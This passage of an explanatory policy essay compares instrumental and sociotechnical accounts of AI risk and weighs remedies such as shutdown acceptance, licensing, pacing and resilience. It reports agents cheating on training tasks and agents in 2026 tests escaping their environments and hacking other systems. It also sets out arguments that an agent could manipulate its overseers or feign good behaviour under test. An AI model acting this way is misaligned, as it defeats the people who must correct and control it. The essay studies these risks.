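| Bans in some sectors | Partly | An agent kept out of power grids and armies has less within reach, though it could break in |
| Acceptance of shutdown | Hardly | The people who can give the order may be the ones who profit from the harm |
| Short horizons | Partly | A recommender has less reason to change people's tastes, but rent software can do its damage month by month |
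| Systems without goals | Partly | The system doesn't pursue revenue, but a landlord can ask it which rent would bring in the most |
| Slower development | Partly | Regulators get more time, but systems already in use continue to do harm |

Obedience is the remedy that most clearly fails for rent-setting software, because landlords have no reason to switch it off and tenants have no authority to. Perfect obedience could even make tenants worse off if less obedient software would have refused to coordinate prices.

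A well-audited objective does not guarantee that an agent will accept oversight. Suppose a hospital, its patients and a regulator agree on an objective for a scheduling agent that covers everything they care about. By Clark's argument, an agent certain of this objective and of its own competence could still have a reason to manipulate the few people who can overrule it.

Clark acknowledges that this argument doesn't apply to Thornley's proposal. The argument assumes an agent that can rank any two outcomes, and a POST agent is designed to be unable to do so.

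### Measures that both explanations support

Some measures help with both threats, though for different reasons. If a person has to approve an agent's actions in a hospital or a bank, that person can catch a decision that would harm a third party, and the agent has fewer chances to take money or access it shouldn't have. The person has to check each action carefully, because someone who approves hundreds an hour may miss both kinds of problem.

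Supporters of both explanations also have reason to limit agents that plan over long periods. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them. Their main reason is the instrumental one, that such an agent could benefit from escaping human control and could behave well in tests for as long as that served its plans. On the sociotechnical account, long-term planning is dangerous because it can let a system gain reward by changing what people want.

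Chan and colleagues suggest limits on computing power, enforced by tracking who uses it, to slow the growth of agency and allow time for countermeasures. They warn that the tracking seriously threatens privacy. Computing power is also a rough proxy for agency, since a small model that works unsupervised for a week may be more agentic than a huge one that answers a single question.

Letting an agent admit that it failed a task is an easier remedy to adopt. Suppose a grader gives an agent one point for a finished task and nothing otherwise, and the agent can't finish honestly. Cheating is then its only chance of a point, however likely the grader is to catch it. If an honest report of failure earns half a point, cheating has a higher expected score only if it is more likely than not to go unnoticed. The grader must also check that the task was impossible, or the agent can earn half a point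 by giving up on hard tasks it could have finished.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), training tasks that a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as being broken or allowing cheating. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

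Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every cybersecurity exercise is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and an agent may draw strange conclusions from that.

Both explanations also support testing before release, but they differ on how much a good result proves. A realistic trial in a few towns could be quite informative about a landlord's pricing program, while good behaviour is weaker evidence about an agent that might recognize the test. Anthropic asks its testers to have a model try to escape from its isolated machine, with no internet connection, before they start the exercise itself. This tests the barrier without relying on the model to behave well.

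Incident reports let one organization learn from another's failure. OpenAI's disclosure of its break-in prompted the search in which Anthropic found the three cases it reported in July. But companies can report only what they notice. A reporting system that also covered sociotechnical harms would have to accept reports from tenants, patients and other outsiders, because a developer's logs rarely record what happens to them.

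### Who may build advanced AI, and whom it should obey

If each developer of advanced agents had an independent 1 percent chance per year of releasing one that people can't control, the chance of at least one such release in a given year would be 63 percent with 100 developers and 3 percent with three licensed developers. But everyone else would then depend on three companies, which could raise prices, shut out critics or use the systems to influence governments, and the power their licences gave them would grow as advanced AI became more useful.

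Large companies may have their own reasons to favour licences. In 2023, Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime for the most advanced models, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the critics' objections. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to have someone else write it, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

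Obedience also increases the power of whoever gives the orders. An agent that does everything its owner asks is easy to correct but also to misuse. One that refuses harmful orders needs some values of its own, which somebody has to choose. This conflict is limited because an agent can accept every order to stop while refusing some orders to act. Such a pricing agent would refuse to coordinate rents but would shut down whenever the landlord asked.

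People would still have to decide who may order an agent to stop. If only the landlord can stop an agent that works for the landlord, the tenants have to rely on the landlord to do it. If a government can stop any agent, it can also stop the ones that help its critics, and if anyone can stop an agent, saboteurs can too.

Attention and money are limited too, although it is unclear how much each research agenda takes from the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less concerned about its immediate harms, but this finding about public concern may not apply to funding.

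Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which took effort away from new features rather than from research on fairness. But companies also decide which harms get special treatment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers risks to national security and large-scale public safety, and leaves other risks to the company's general governance programme. Rent increases caused by AI would probably fall under that programme, so tenants' protection would depend on how seriously Microsoft takes it.

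### Restriction or resilience

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restriction as the main strategy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly even when invention is fast. They argue that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce, since the cost of reproducing any given capability tends to fall. It would also create single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

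They favour *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can block a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. Their other measures include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders. Some of the 2026 break-ins support this approach, since PyPI removed the malicious package and a maintainer refused the malicious code without needing to know anything about the agents' goals.

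The main objection to relying on resilience is that people must survive the first serious failure and still be able to act. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the *precautionary principle*, under which people should avoid experiments that might cause a catastrophe if nobody knows how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a takeover by a misaligned system is highly speculative, and that policies to prevent it could make society more fragile in other ways. They also accept that some measures they favor, such as competition and openly released models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

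Their argument is persuasive about fraud and many other forms of misuse, where defenders can learn from each attack, but less so about agents in development. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented them.

Temporary restriction could also give people time to build resilience. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company may have to pace development so that society can "harden". A pause with a planned end is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, unlike a permanent licence for a few companies.

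### Where practice stands in December 2026

The Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The shutdown requirement addresses the instrumental threat. The second requirement addresses both the instrumental and sociotechnical threats, but it protects third parties only if the rules mention them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is too early to say whether models would follow it.

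Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work that includes alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

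These steps mainly address misaligned or stolen models and do little about how businesses use the models already on sale. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and a delay at one company doesn't slow its rivals.

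Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, but if each does better by racing whatever the other does, both will race. Even people who want to slow down because they fear power-seeking agents therefore face a problem of competition and incentives, which is the subject of the sociotechnical account.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry. Others doubt the company's sincerity, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.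 Critics aren’t convinced*) that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He said this before the training delay, which is some evidence against his view, though not much if the forecasters are right. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, without waiting for an international agreement.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. Internal controls are best suited to agents that exceed their instructions. Auditors could also look for harm to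 third parties, but only if the standards require it.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and addresses both threats. It bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates others according to the risk in each setting, an approach that largely fits the sociotechnical account. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

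Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. The outcome could therefore depend on how the law treats a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation but reached the live internet. Applying the law from the day a product goes on sale makes sense if the harm comes from how people use it, but if the harm comes from what a capable agent does to reach its goal, the danger can begin months earlier, on the developer's own machines.
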